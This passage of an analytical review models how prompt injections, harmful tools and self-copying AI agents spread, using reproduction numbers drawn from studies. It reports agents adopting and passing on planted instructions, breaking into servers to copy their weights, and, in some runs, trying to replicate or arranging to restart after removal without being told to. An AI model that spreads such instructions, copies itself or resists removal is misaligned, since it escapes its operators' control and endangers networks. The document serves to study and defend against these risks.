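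The researchers also measured where the instructions got lost. Hardly any of the loss was in memory, since assistants almost always kept the goal for as long as 15 time steps. An assistant that read an infected file adopted the goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More of the loss came when assistants wrote new files. Those that held the goal included it in about 85% of their new files with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, but only about half as often with the other two models.

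Multiplying the rates for writing and adopting gives the number of new carriers each time a clean assistant reads a carrier's file, which is about 0.29 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By this rough calculation, the process is above the threshold if clean assistants read each carrier's files more than about 3.4 times with Luna, or 1.2 times with DeepSeek. So with the same model, the process could be subcritical in one office and supercritical in another. In the simulations, spread didn't rise steadily with how often people exchanged files, but this isn't a clean test because the busiest groups were also the largest and ran the longest.

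In these experiments, the assistants sent their new files to an outside server, which restored the full text of the instructions and so removed many of the copying errors that would otherwise build up. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was run without the server. In that test, 38% of runs reached hop 1, 30% reached hop 2 and 12% reached hop 3. Assistants that held the instructions left them out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. Most of the copies that got through were intact, so chains ended more often because assistants left the instructions out than because they reworded them.

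Even with the server, some copies were incomplete. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants adopted the goal, but only 71% also kept the instructions for passing it on. Assistants with the instructions and those with only the goal are different types because they differ in how likely they are to spread the goal, so counting both as "infected" overstates how many can continue the chain.

The results also come from instructions that the researchers had revised for each model until they spread well in trial runs. This took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571, when about a fifth of runs were reaching hop 2. An ordinary malicious document would probably spread less. Instructions with more harmful goals, such as weakening a security control, also spread less. The share of runs reaching hop 4 fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna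 and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Reproduction numbers from groups of thirty

To test how far the instructions could spread, the researchers built three groups of 30 assistants and ran each group once with each of four models, for 12 runs in total. Each run started with three infected files and lasted up to 60 time steps. The goal reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and at least 90% with the other two models. The longest chain had eight hops.

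The researchers used logs of which files each assistant had read to attribute each new infection to the last file from an infected source that the assistant had read beforehand. They counted offspring and estimated a reproduction number $R$ for assistants infected in the first 15 steps, while most others were still clean. They also fitted a negative binomial distribution to get the dispersion parameter $k$. The last two columns of the table come from solving $q = f(q)$ with these estimates.

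| Model | Early $R$ | $k$ | Extinction probability | The same with Poisson offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | above 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Kimi-K2.6 has the highest reproduction number and GPT-5.6 Luna the lowest, but a line starting from one infected assistant is more likely to die out with Kimi-K2.6. A few assistants did most of the spreading with Kimi-K2.6. With Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, so the distribution of infections per assistant is close to Poisson.

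The researchers warn that one assistant, which infected 19 others, inflates the Kimi-K2.6 estimate of $R$. Only 25 assistants were infected early enough to count, and together they infected 53 others. Without that assistant, the other 24 average 1.4 each. If $k$ stayed at 0.37, the extinction probability would then be 0.83. But removing the most extreme case would also raise $k$, and with Poisson offspring the probability would be only 0.48. So we can't tell from these three runs whether most single introductions would fail.

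The table probably overstates the chance of extinction for another reason. The fit for $k$ appears to include assistants infected late in a run, when few clean ones were left to infect. Those assistants add zeros to the offspring counts, which makes reproduction look more uneven than it was at the start. If each run began with three independent lines, the table's probabilities would imply about a 2% chance that all 12 runs took off, yet all 12 did. The researchers also arranged the file exchanges to keep outbreaks from dying out, for instance by giving each assistant several files that could carry the goal. The absence of failures is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in an ordinary office.

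Across all 12 runs, 53% of the 318 infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. Much of that 53% is expected. In a finished outbreak, infected assistants cause fewer than one infection each on average, because the starters count as infected but no other assistant infected them. The average here was at most 0.9, and under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9, 41% of assistants would infect nobody.

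One document shows why files need a type of their own. In a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant wrote a file at step 5 that directly infected 14 others over the next 41 steps. Those 14 and everyone they went on to infect account for 22 of the run's 30 infections. The typical infected file was much less durable, with a median delay of three steps between being written and infecting a reader.

In another run with the same model, the first assistant to read one of the three starting files didn't adopt the goal, but the file stayed in circulation and three other assistants later picked up the goal from it. Their lines make up 25 of that run's 28 infections. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, one line produced no new infections for 23 steps, so an observer who watched only the assistants would have had good reason to think it had died out. It then infected five more assistants.

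### Tools copied within a library

Code can spread in a similar way. Some coding agents keep a library of tools they have written. For each task, the agent reads the code of the stored tools whose descriptions match the task best, then writes a new tool and adds it to the library. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes reproduce a stored tool's harmful code in the new one. The researchers added eight harmful tools to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave six language models 153 tasks each. Depending on the model, between 20% and 42% of tasks produced a new harmful tool, even though the agents never ran the planted ones.

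Wu and colleagues then tested whether the spread would continue without the planted tools. They removed them after the first round and ran five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library with tools the agent had just written. With Qwen3, the share of tasks that produced a harmful tool roughly doubled, to 68%. It rose by about five percentage points with Gemma4, stayed about level with Devstral, halved with GPT-OSS, and fell almost to zero with MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

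To explain the difference, they treat each harmful tool in the library as a member of a Galton-Watson process, with one round as one generation. The reproduction number is a product of three factors:

$$\rho = c\,q\,\phi.$$

Here $c$ is the chance that an agent copies the harmful code when it retrieves the tool, $q$ is the number of tasks per round that retrieve the tool (not an extinction probability), and $\phi$ is the share of newly written tools that enter the library. The table compares the predictions with the average growth per round in the number of tasks that produced a harmful tool.

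| Model | Copying rate $c$ | Retrievals $q$ | Predicted $\rho$ | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.44 | 18.3 | 7.3 | 1.15 |
| Gemma4 | 0.32 | 18.5 | 4.4 | 1.04 |
| Devstral | 0.52 | 16.7 | 6.6 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.20 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax | 0.31 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.45 | 12.3 | 5.5 | 0.46 |

The fit is poor. All six predictions are above 1, but three of the models clearly declined. Wu and colleagues say the predictions are roughly ten times too high, but the ratio of predicted to observed values ranges from 1.5 for GPT-OSS to 12 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also note that the predictions put DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Devstral in the wrong order, and the same is true of GPT-OSS and MiniMax.

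Part of the gap comes from applying a model of early spread after that phase has ended. Qwen3 wrote about 53 harmful tools in the first round. At 7.3 offspring each, these would produce nearly 390 in the next round. But there are only 153 tasks, and each adds at most one tool, so the effective reproduction number has to fall immediately, whatever it would be in an unlimited library. The observed growth is also an average over five rounds, including any in which the spread had levelled off, so it doesn't estimate the same quantity.

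This doesn't explain why the harmful tools disappeared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copied readily. Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to retrieval. If no agent reads a tool, it has no offspring, however high the copying rate. In the five rounds after the planted tools had gone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax each ran 765 tasks, and none of these retrieved a harmful tool that either model had written. The other four models had between 287 and 741 such retrievals.

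The prediction missed this because Wu and colleagues measured $q$ by adding each harmful tool to the original library by itself and counting how many tasks retrieved it. In the experiment, each harmful tool competed with everything else the model had written. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to write tools for one narrow purpose, while Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote general helpers that matched many later tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model's own harmless tools crowded out the harmful ones, but they haven't tested this directly.

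So three of the six models stayed infected because their copies were still being both retrieved and copied. Qwen3 provides the strongest evidence that the spread can sustain itself. Gemma4's rise was about seven tasks out of 153, which could easily be chance. Five rounds are also too few to tell a level trend from a slow decline.

Wu and colleagues also report a threshold in how fast the library turns over. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of tasks that produced a harmful tool levelled off near 53% when they replaced half of the library each round. When they replaced three quarters, the share reached 60% and was still rising. But the planted tools evidently stayed in the library during this test, since the infection collapsed at the same turnover rate once those tools were gone. The plateau may therefore reflect a steady supply of infection from the planted tools.

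The three factors help in choosing a remedy. A short warning in the agent's standing instructions lowers $c$, and it cut the share of tasks that produced a harmful tool to at most 6.7%. Keeping new tools out of the searchable library until someone approves them makes $q$ zero. Deleting only the attacker's original tools changes neither $c$ nor $q$ for the copies that remain.

### Messages between agents

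*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that agents pass on through shared chat channels. The study ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network using OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. A trial succeeded if the receiving agent stored the instructions, carried out the harmful action and later passed the instructions on. The success rate ranged from 40% to 84% across five language models.

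Zhang and colleagues project spread by multiplying the success rate by five contacts per agent, which gives reproduction numbers from 2.0 to 4.2. They calculate that 95–97% of 40,000 agents would end up infected if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each cycle of interaction, and 37–58% if operators cleaned half.

The conclusion depends on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. With one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned each cycle, the infection dies out in the same model at the average success rate. The figures from 2.0 to 4.2 also cover only one cycle. An agent with a 5% chance of being cleaned per cycle stays infected for 20 cycles on average, so at a 40% success rate it would infect about 40 others if it met five new, uninfected agents each cycle.

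Agents in a chat group mostly meet the same agents repeatedly. An agent that has five fixed contacts and got the instructions from one of them can infect at most four more, however long it stays infected. If each of those four gets one trial at a 40% success rate, it infects only 1.6 on average. The projection also gives every agent the same number of contacts, which leaves out the unevenness in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human observers, other message traffic and different security settings would slow real spread.

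The paper counts a trial as a success only if the instructions both reproduce and cause harm, which can make a defence seem to stop the spread when it only stops the harm. Restricting the commands that agents could run prevented the harmful action, so the overall success rate fell to zero. But agents still passed on the instructions in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. Only isolating the agents' file changes from the main system stopped the spread. The reproduction number depends on whether agents pass the instructions on, even if they do no harm.

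Zhang and colleagues also sent the instructions along 90 chains of up to five hops, with one receiving agent at each hop. The chance of success per hop was 0.86 when agents shared a link and 0.96 when they shared a tool package. It was 0.74 when they had to write the instructions out themselves, because the wording became weaker and vaguer with each retelling. These tests measure how well the text survives copying. They can't give a reproduction number above 1, because each agent has only one possible recipient.

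The number of possible recipients also matters in the experiments in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one of them a belief to spread, such as devotion to whales or the view that AI should dominate humans. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly argued for the belief. When the first agent could message all the others, harmless beliefs generally spread well. Harmful ones took hold with some models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but not with others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

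When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, adoption was low because the belief usually failed at the second step. The starting agent may therefore have caused much of the spread in the first arrangement by itself, since it could in principle have infected all five others without any of them infecting anyone. An estimate of whether a belief can sustain itself has to be based on how often agents that caught it from others pass it on.

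### Evidence from outside these experiments

Self-copying instructions have also emerged during OpenAI's adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI's September 2026 report *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* describes instructions that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tools. Estimating the instructions' reproduction number would require counts of how many agents received each copy and passed it on.

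Counts from public systems don't show who copied from whom. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report that 506 posts with instructions aimed at AI readers appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Wu and colleagues cite an audit that found 157 deliberately malicious tools among 98,380 in public marketplaces. All 506 posts could have started independently and produced no offspring, or most could descend from a few. The researchers who simulated the assistants could tell these cases apart because they had a log of every file each assistant read before it wrote its own.

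## AI agents that copy themselves or start other agents

Instructions can spread only among agents that somebody is already running. An agent that copies itself creates new agents, so it needs a way onto a new machine and computing power for each copy. An AI agent consists of a language model, which is mainly a large file of numbers called weights, and a controlling program, which passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Its offspring may contain both parts or only the program, or may be another session of the same model.

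### Three kinds of offspring

A full copy has its own weights and runs without outside help, so it needs a machine with plenty of disk space and a powerful graphics processor (GPU). Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The largest has about 119 GB of weights and runs on two data-centre GPUs, which rent for $5–8 an hour. The smaller ones need one GPU, at $1–2 an hour.

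A program copy contains only the controlling program and sends its requests to a model running elsewhere. It fits on an office computer or a networked printer, so it has many more possible hosts, but it depends on access to a model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm of this kind and found that one GPU could serve roughly three to six requests at a time. Once the copies fully use that capacity, further copies slow the others down instead of adding attempts.

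A sub-agent is a new session that an agent starts for a particular task, usually with the same model service and account. It works within the parent's budget and permissions. Suppose an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and the resulting nine may not start any. Agents at each depth are a separate type and can start only agents at the next depth, so the spectral radius is 0 even though the number of new agents triples twice. Without the depth limit, the spectral radius would be 3, at least until the budget ran out.

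Program copies and sub-agents that use one model service all stop when the service does. Losing the service is a shared shock, like WannaCry's kill switch. If each of 100 full copies independently has a 10% chance of removal this week, the chance of losing all of them is $10^{-100}$. If 100 program copies instead rely on one service that has a 10% chance of being cut off this week, the chance of losing all of them is at least 10%.

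A model could also train a successor instead of copying its own weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a new model on 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of output from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Training took about two days on a rented GPU. The successor kept only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard tests. If ability keeps dropping like this, the reproduction number falls with each generation. Copying the weights is exact and takes far less computation, so it is the more relevant case here.

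### Attempts times success

Let $a$ be the average number of attempts an agent makes before somebody removes it, and $p$ the chance that an attempt yields a working copy that can itself copy. If $p$ is the same for every attempt, the reproduction number is

$$m = a\,p.$$

Suppose that every agent makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability 0.1375. Then $m = 8 \times 0.1375 = 1.1$. If the attempts are independent, the generating function is

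$$f(s) = (0.8625 + 0.1375\,s)^8.$$

An agent has no offspring with probability $0.8625^8$, or about 0.31. At $s = 0.8$ the bracket is 0.9725, and its eighth power is again about 0.80. The probability of extinction is therefore about 0.80, and of survival about 0.20. If defenders remove each agent one attempt earlier, $m$ falls to 0.96 and extinction is certain.

The chance of survival also depends on when agents are removed. If an agent instead has a one-in-nine chance of removal before each attempt, it still makes eight attempts on average and $m$ is still 1.1. But some agents now make no attempts and others make dozens, and the chance of survival falls to 0.09.

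A success rate from a single test measures only $p$, or part of it. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten but gets caught after one attempt has $m = 0.9$, so its line must die out, after ten agents on average. An agent that succeeds one time in fifty but can make 100 attempts has $m = 2$. The test also has to check that the copy can reproduce. If half of the copies run but can't attack anything, $m$ is half the value calculated from the success rate.

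### From component tasks to whole copies

Studies from 2025 measured parts of this process. According to Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues got an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, to copy itself in 70% of trials, but gave it access to the target machine from the start. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues, separately tested whether a model could obtain resources, get model weights out, install them and stay active. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, where a task counted as solved if any of ten tries succeeded. If the tries are independent, a model can score 50% on that measure by succeeding in about 7% of them.

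The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured a rise in success on such tasks from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The success rate for making a whole copy could be lower. If a copy required five steps in a row, each with an independent 60% chance of success, about 8% of attempts would succeed.

Air and colleagues also report that the Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. An agent that never tries has $a = 0$, whatever its abilities. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, found that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure with access to a cluster of machines. A human can also tell an agent to copy itself, and if the agent passes that instruction on, its copies will try as well.

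### Copying weights from server to server

Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, ran more than 1,000 trials that combined breaking in and copying. They told an agent to break into one named server with a single easy weakness and no defences, and set up a working model there with a controlling program. A trial succeeded if the new model answered requests. The last column below is the number of attempts an agent would need for $m$ to exceed 1, if every running copy could reproduce and a refusal counted as a failed attempt.

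| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all trials | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% | 14 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% | 4 |

More attempts failed after the break-in than during it. Of the 47 agents that ran the largest model and didn't refuse, 30 gained full control of the server, 15 of those started the sub-agent that was supposed to do the copying, and 9 of the sub-agents finished. The sub-agent is an intermediate type, like the mosquito that carries an infection from one person to another. Each agent produced an average of 15/47 = 0.32 sub-agents, and each sub-agent produced an average of 9/15 = 0.6 working copies. Multiplying the two gives 0.19 working copies per agent, which is the 19% in the table.

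The researchers tested whether copies could copy themselves by saving successful copies and starting new trials from them against other servers. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third. The copies gained full control more often than the original agents did (94% and 96%, compared with 64%), but they completed the installation less often. The servers differed between stages, so it isn't clear whether the copies had become less capable.

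In most of these trials the researchers started the next stage themselves. The closest measurement of $p$ comes from a version in which the sub-agent also had to launch the next attacker. With the largest model, 2 of 32 trials succeeded. This is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 20%, so the number of attempts needed for $m$ to exceed 1 could be anywhere from 5 to about 60.

The researchers also set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It copied itself from each machine to the next, without human help, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At the 33% rate in the table, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The run shows that a chain is possible, but a single chain with one target at each step can't show that $m$ is above 1.

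The most widely quoted result is an 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had no access to its own weights, so it installed those of Qwen3.5-122B, and its offspring are therefore of a different type. With one attempt per agent, the reproduction matrix for Opus and Qwen has rows (0, 0.81) and (0, 0.19), and its spectral radius is 0.19. A more capable founder produces more first-generation copies, but whether the line can last depends on how many copies Qwen then makes.

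### A worm that works out its own attacks

WannaCry could infect only machines with one particular weakness. The worm that Guan and colleagues built uses an open-weight model to examine each machine and devise an attack. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4. Chains of copies reached 5.1 generations per run on average and seven at most.

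Guan and colleagues report that 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, but the counts they list for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about a third. Of the successful break-ins, 88% led to a running copy, so each attempt produced about 0.3 copies on average. At that rate, an agent must make at least four attempts for $m$ to exceed 1.

Nobody was removing agents in the experiment, so it doesn't show how many attempts an agent would make before removal. Agents made an average of about three attempts each over the week. In an average run, 21.4 agents, counting the founder, started 20.4 copies, or about 0.95 each. As with the infected assistants, the average over a complete family tree is always below 1, however fast the tree grew, so this figure isn't an estimate of $m$.

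The number of infected machines also grew roughly linearly at first, whereas a supercritical branching process grows exponentially. One likely reason is that some machines were much easier to infect than others. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on the easiest machine and in 1 of 54 on the hardest, so the average chance of success fell as the easy machines ran out.

These were program copies, and each sent its requests back through its chain of parents to the first machine, which passed them to a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to switch to other stolen GPUs if one fails, and argue that it therefore has no single point of failure. But the 15 runs didn't test this, and turning off the pool would have stopped every copy.

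Separate trials tested full copying on the five machines that stood in for GPU servers. The worm started with full control of the machine. In 22 of 32 trials (69%), it installed a working model and a copy of itself that used that model. In 30 of the 32, it installed at least a copy of its program.

These figures let us estimate how many attempts the worm would need to sustain itself if it had to rely on stolen GPUs. In the main runs, 56 of the 996 attempts succeeded against GPU machines. If 69% of those successes had led to a full copy, each attempt would have produced about 0.04 full copies on average, compared with 0.3 copies of any kind. A full copy and the program copies that depend on it would together have to make about 26 attempts to produce another full copy. They would need more attempts in a network where fewer than five in 33 machines had a suitable GPU.

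One run that Guan and colleagues excluded from their results shows how hard removal can be. They had accidentally left a file with administrator passwords in the worm's code. The worm found the file and spread quickly, and after 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand. They missed one, which still had the passwords and soon infected much of the network again. In effect, finding the passwords had turned the copies into a new type with a much higher $p$. In two other runs, agents that had not been told to do so arranged for their copies to restart automatically after removal, which would increase $a$.

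### Weights, hardware and easy targets

Some experts doubt that such a process could spread outside a laboratory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence points out that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm. Early detection lowers $a$, and experts quoted in the article expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Hintze agrees that covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect.

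Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that some agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending their own. They also point out that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, an agent could make 240 attempts in ten days, and even a 6% success rate would give an $m$ of about 15.

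This calculation assumes that the agent can reach 240 suitable servers. If only one in a hundred of the machines it tries has the right GPU and a weakness it can use, $m$ drops to 0.15. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them large enough for their worm's model, but that figure doesn't show how many an attacker could reach.

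The test networks were also easy to attack. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, who says such environments are "like soft jelly" and that even moderate monitoring could make the results much less alarming. Both research teams acknowledge that their test networks differ from real ones. Every machine in the worm's network had at least one planted weakness. If only one in ten machines were vulnerable, and the worm spent as much effort on the rest, it would need more than 30 attempts per agent instead of four.

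The main reply is that success rates are rising quickly. On the same test, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of trials, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6 in 81%, and all three were released within nine months. This is strong evidence that ability was the limit on that test in 2025. But $p$ can't exceed 1, so going from 81% to perfect performance on that test would raise $m$ by only about a quarter. Further progress matters mostly for harder targets, where $p$ is still low.

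An agent could rent servers instead of breaking into them, but it would then need a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. According to *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside systems already built to run powerful models. An AI company's own servers already have the GPUs and software, which would raise $p$, but all the copies would then be on machines that one company can switch off.

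Smaller models would have more possible hosts. In October 2026, Anthropic published tests on household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic projected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 and would copy their own weights soon after. This forecast concerns $p$, and the number of attempts before removal would need a separate estimate.

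Small devices have little memory, so a full copy may need several of them. Playtech.ro's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* reports that Anthropic ran one model, slowly, across 15 cheap Android TV devices. Such a copy has to capture 15 hosts before it can start work. If losing any one of them stops it, and owners disconnect their devices independently at the same rate, it lasts on average a fifteenth as long as a copy on a single device. Spare devices would make it last longer, but each copy would then need more hosts.

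## From measured reproduction to a claim about persistence or extinction

Suppose a company tests whether malicious instructions can spread among its AI agents, finds a spectral radius below 1, and concludes that any such spread will die out. Even if the measurement is accurate, the conclusion needs five premises:

1. The process consists of members that produce further members.
2. The matrix includes every type that the process can reach.
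3. The entries stay the same outside the test.
4. Members succeed or fail independently.
5. Nothing reintroduces the process once it has died out.

### Does anything reproduce?

A growing number of compromised agents doesn't show that agents are compromising one another. If a bad software update compromises 10,000 agents at once, the reproduction matrix may contain only zeros. Matsuoka treats a common release or broadcast as an outside event that doesn't belong in the matrix. The theorem still applies to what those agents do next, but only if somebody eventually cleans them, because a branching process assumes that members drop out. If an agent stays compromised for years, the compromised population hasn't died out, even if that agent infects nobody.

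AI research is a harder case. AI systems help to build their successors, which may then be better at research, and people often ask whether this feedback is above or below a critical level. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number" for it:

$$R_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the proportional increase in later research productivity that a small gain in AI research capability could bring. The factor $\chi$ is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and release into the next system. The denominator $\sigma$ is the proportional loss of productivity that comes with the same gain because the easier discoveries have already been made. If a gain could make research 3% more productive, two-thirds of that increase survives, and further progress becomes 4% harder, then $R_{AI}$ is 2/4 = 0.5.

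The threshold at $R_{AI} = 1$ determines whether the effect of an extra improvement grows or dies out. If one of two identical laboratories gets a small head start, its lead grows over successive development cycles when $R_{AI}$ is above 1. When $R_{AI}$ is below 1, the lead shrinks, because the leader reaches the harder problems sooner and the feedback doesn't fully make up for the added difficulty. Both laboratories keep advancing in either case, so below the threshold only the effect of the head start dies out. In Burtsev's model, research continues at a baseline rate even without feedback, whereas a branching process with no members can't restart.

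Values of $R_{AI}$ below 1 still speed up progress, because the model multiplies the baseline rate by a factor that exceeds 1 whenever feedback is positive. In Burtsev's "smooth scaling" scenario, $R_{AI}$ never exceeds about 0.18, but feedback still makes research about 24% more productive at the point where capability is halfway to the limit of the current research approach. Burtsev places human-level general AI at this halfway point, which the scenario reaches after 21.4 years instead of the 24 it would take without feedback. It reaches superintelligence, placed at 80% of the limit, after 74 years instead of 96. These times are only illustrations, since Burtsev acknowledges that no direct measurements constrain the main parameters.

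An $R_{AI}$ above 1 doesn't guarantee lasting acceleration either. As research nears the limit of one approach, $\sigma$ rises and $R_{AI}$ falls back below 1, unless a breakthrough moves the limit. Fast progress is also poor evidence that $R_{AI}$ is above 1. In the model, more researchers and computing power speed up both the gains and the arrival of harder problems, so $R_{AI}$ stays the same.

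Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold and make a rough attempt to measure it. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, or 0.6 of the required value, and think it has been rising. They describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out", which means only that the growth rate falls. For example, if algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 and improves at a rate equal to its own square root, it reaches 36 after ten units of time and 121 after twenty, while its growth rate falls from 100% to 17% and then 9%.

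One could instead count each improvement as a member of the population and the later improvements it makes possible as its offspring. People would keep adding improvements of their own, so if the average number of offspring were below 1, this would be a subcritical process with steady arrivals. If each improvement led directly to 0.6 others on average, each one from outside would produce an average of 2.5 in total, including itself. A number below 1 would therefore measure how much AI adds to human research and wouldn't predict that research stops.

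### Missing types and rare changes

For processes that do have members, such as copied instructions, the list of types can be incomplete. Leaving out a type can make a supercritical process look subcritical, but not the reverse, because adding rows and columns of non-negative numbers to a matrix never lowers its spectral radius. Nobody can prove by observation alone that a list is complete, so any claim of extinction is open to the objection that a type is missing.

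The number of births observed determines the strength of the usual argument that a new type would have appeared by now if it were at all likely. If each birth has a chance $p$ of producing a new type, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent births is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $n$ births without a new type rule out values of $p$ above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ruling out a chance of 1% per birth takes about 300 births without a new type.

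That may be far too few. Suppose the known type has a reproduction number of 0.9 and 100 of its members escape into a real network. Their lines will include about 900 births, so a chance of just under 1% per birth would still produce about nine members of a new type. To show that the expected number of such members is below 0.01, we would need about 270,000 births without a change, or 300 times as many as we expect in the real network.

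The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that nobody is trying to make them succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure breaks both assumptions. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, after about 570 trial runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, only about a tenth of recent runs had reached a second assistant. The rate then stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 runs and eventually passed one half. Applying the $3/n$ rule during that stretch would have given an upper bound far below the later rate.

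A stronger reply explains why the new type can't spread. If the operating system prevents an agent from writing to shared files or sending messages, the agent can't pass on any instructions by those routes, however they are worded. This reply holds only if the restriction covers every route and is outside the agent's control.

### Different settings and shared conditions

An entry measured in a test may have a different value in use. Matsuoka points out that none of the 82 readable public configurations in the AgentWorm study had enabled the sandbox that stopped the attack in the study's tests by restricting what an agent can do to its host machine. Attackers also adapt to defences. Matsuoka cites a study in which adaptive attackers bypassed most of twelve defences more than 90% of the time, although many of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

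The company can reply by testing the configuration it actually uses against attackers who know its defences. A spectral radius far below 1 also helps. Multiplying every matrix entry by the same factor multiplies the spectral radius by that factor, so a system at 0.38, like Matsuoka's better-protected example, stays subcritical until all its entries are about 2.6 times as high. A system at 0.95 reaches 1 after an increase of about 5%.

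A claim of extinction can be justified even if members don't reproduce independently, because the formula for the mean population still holds. If each member has on average at most 0.9 offspring, whatever has happened so far, extinction is certain even if all members of a generation succeed or fail together.

Shared conditions that last can make an average reproduction number misleading. Suppose half of all offices use a setting that gives a reproduction number of 1.4, and the other half use one that gives 0.4. Tests spread evenly over both would give an average of 0.9. As in the earlier examples of pooled averages, this looks safe, but the process can persist in half of the offices. Treating each setting as its own type gives the correct spectral radius of 1.4.

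An infection can be reintroduced after it dies out. For example, an administrator may remove the last infected agent and then restore an infected memory file from a backup. Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding memories and configurations from sources known to be clean, and checking that other agents don't send the old contents back. If the company hasn't found and closed the sources of reinfection, it can claim that each chain of infection will end, but not that the system will stay clean.

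### When the measured value is above 1

The opposite argument is that the process will persist because the spectral radius is above 1. Missing types don't weaken this argument, and reintroduction strengthens it. But the theorem shows only that the process can survive, not that it will.

A supercritical process may die out by chance soon after it starts, and when reproduction is very uneven, most processes that start from a single founder do. But a determined attacker can try again or start with many founders, which makes eventual success likely unless the attempts all fail for the same reason, such as the loss of a model service that every copy needs.

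Independence therefore matters much more for a claim of persistence than for a claim of extinction. The same is true of the assumption that the entries stay the same, because people respond to an outbreak they notice. An experiment in which nobody removes infected agents measures how a process spreads without a response, but defenders may later push the number below 1.

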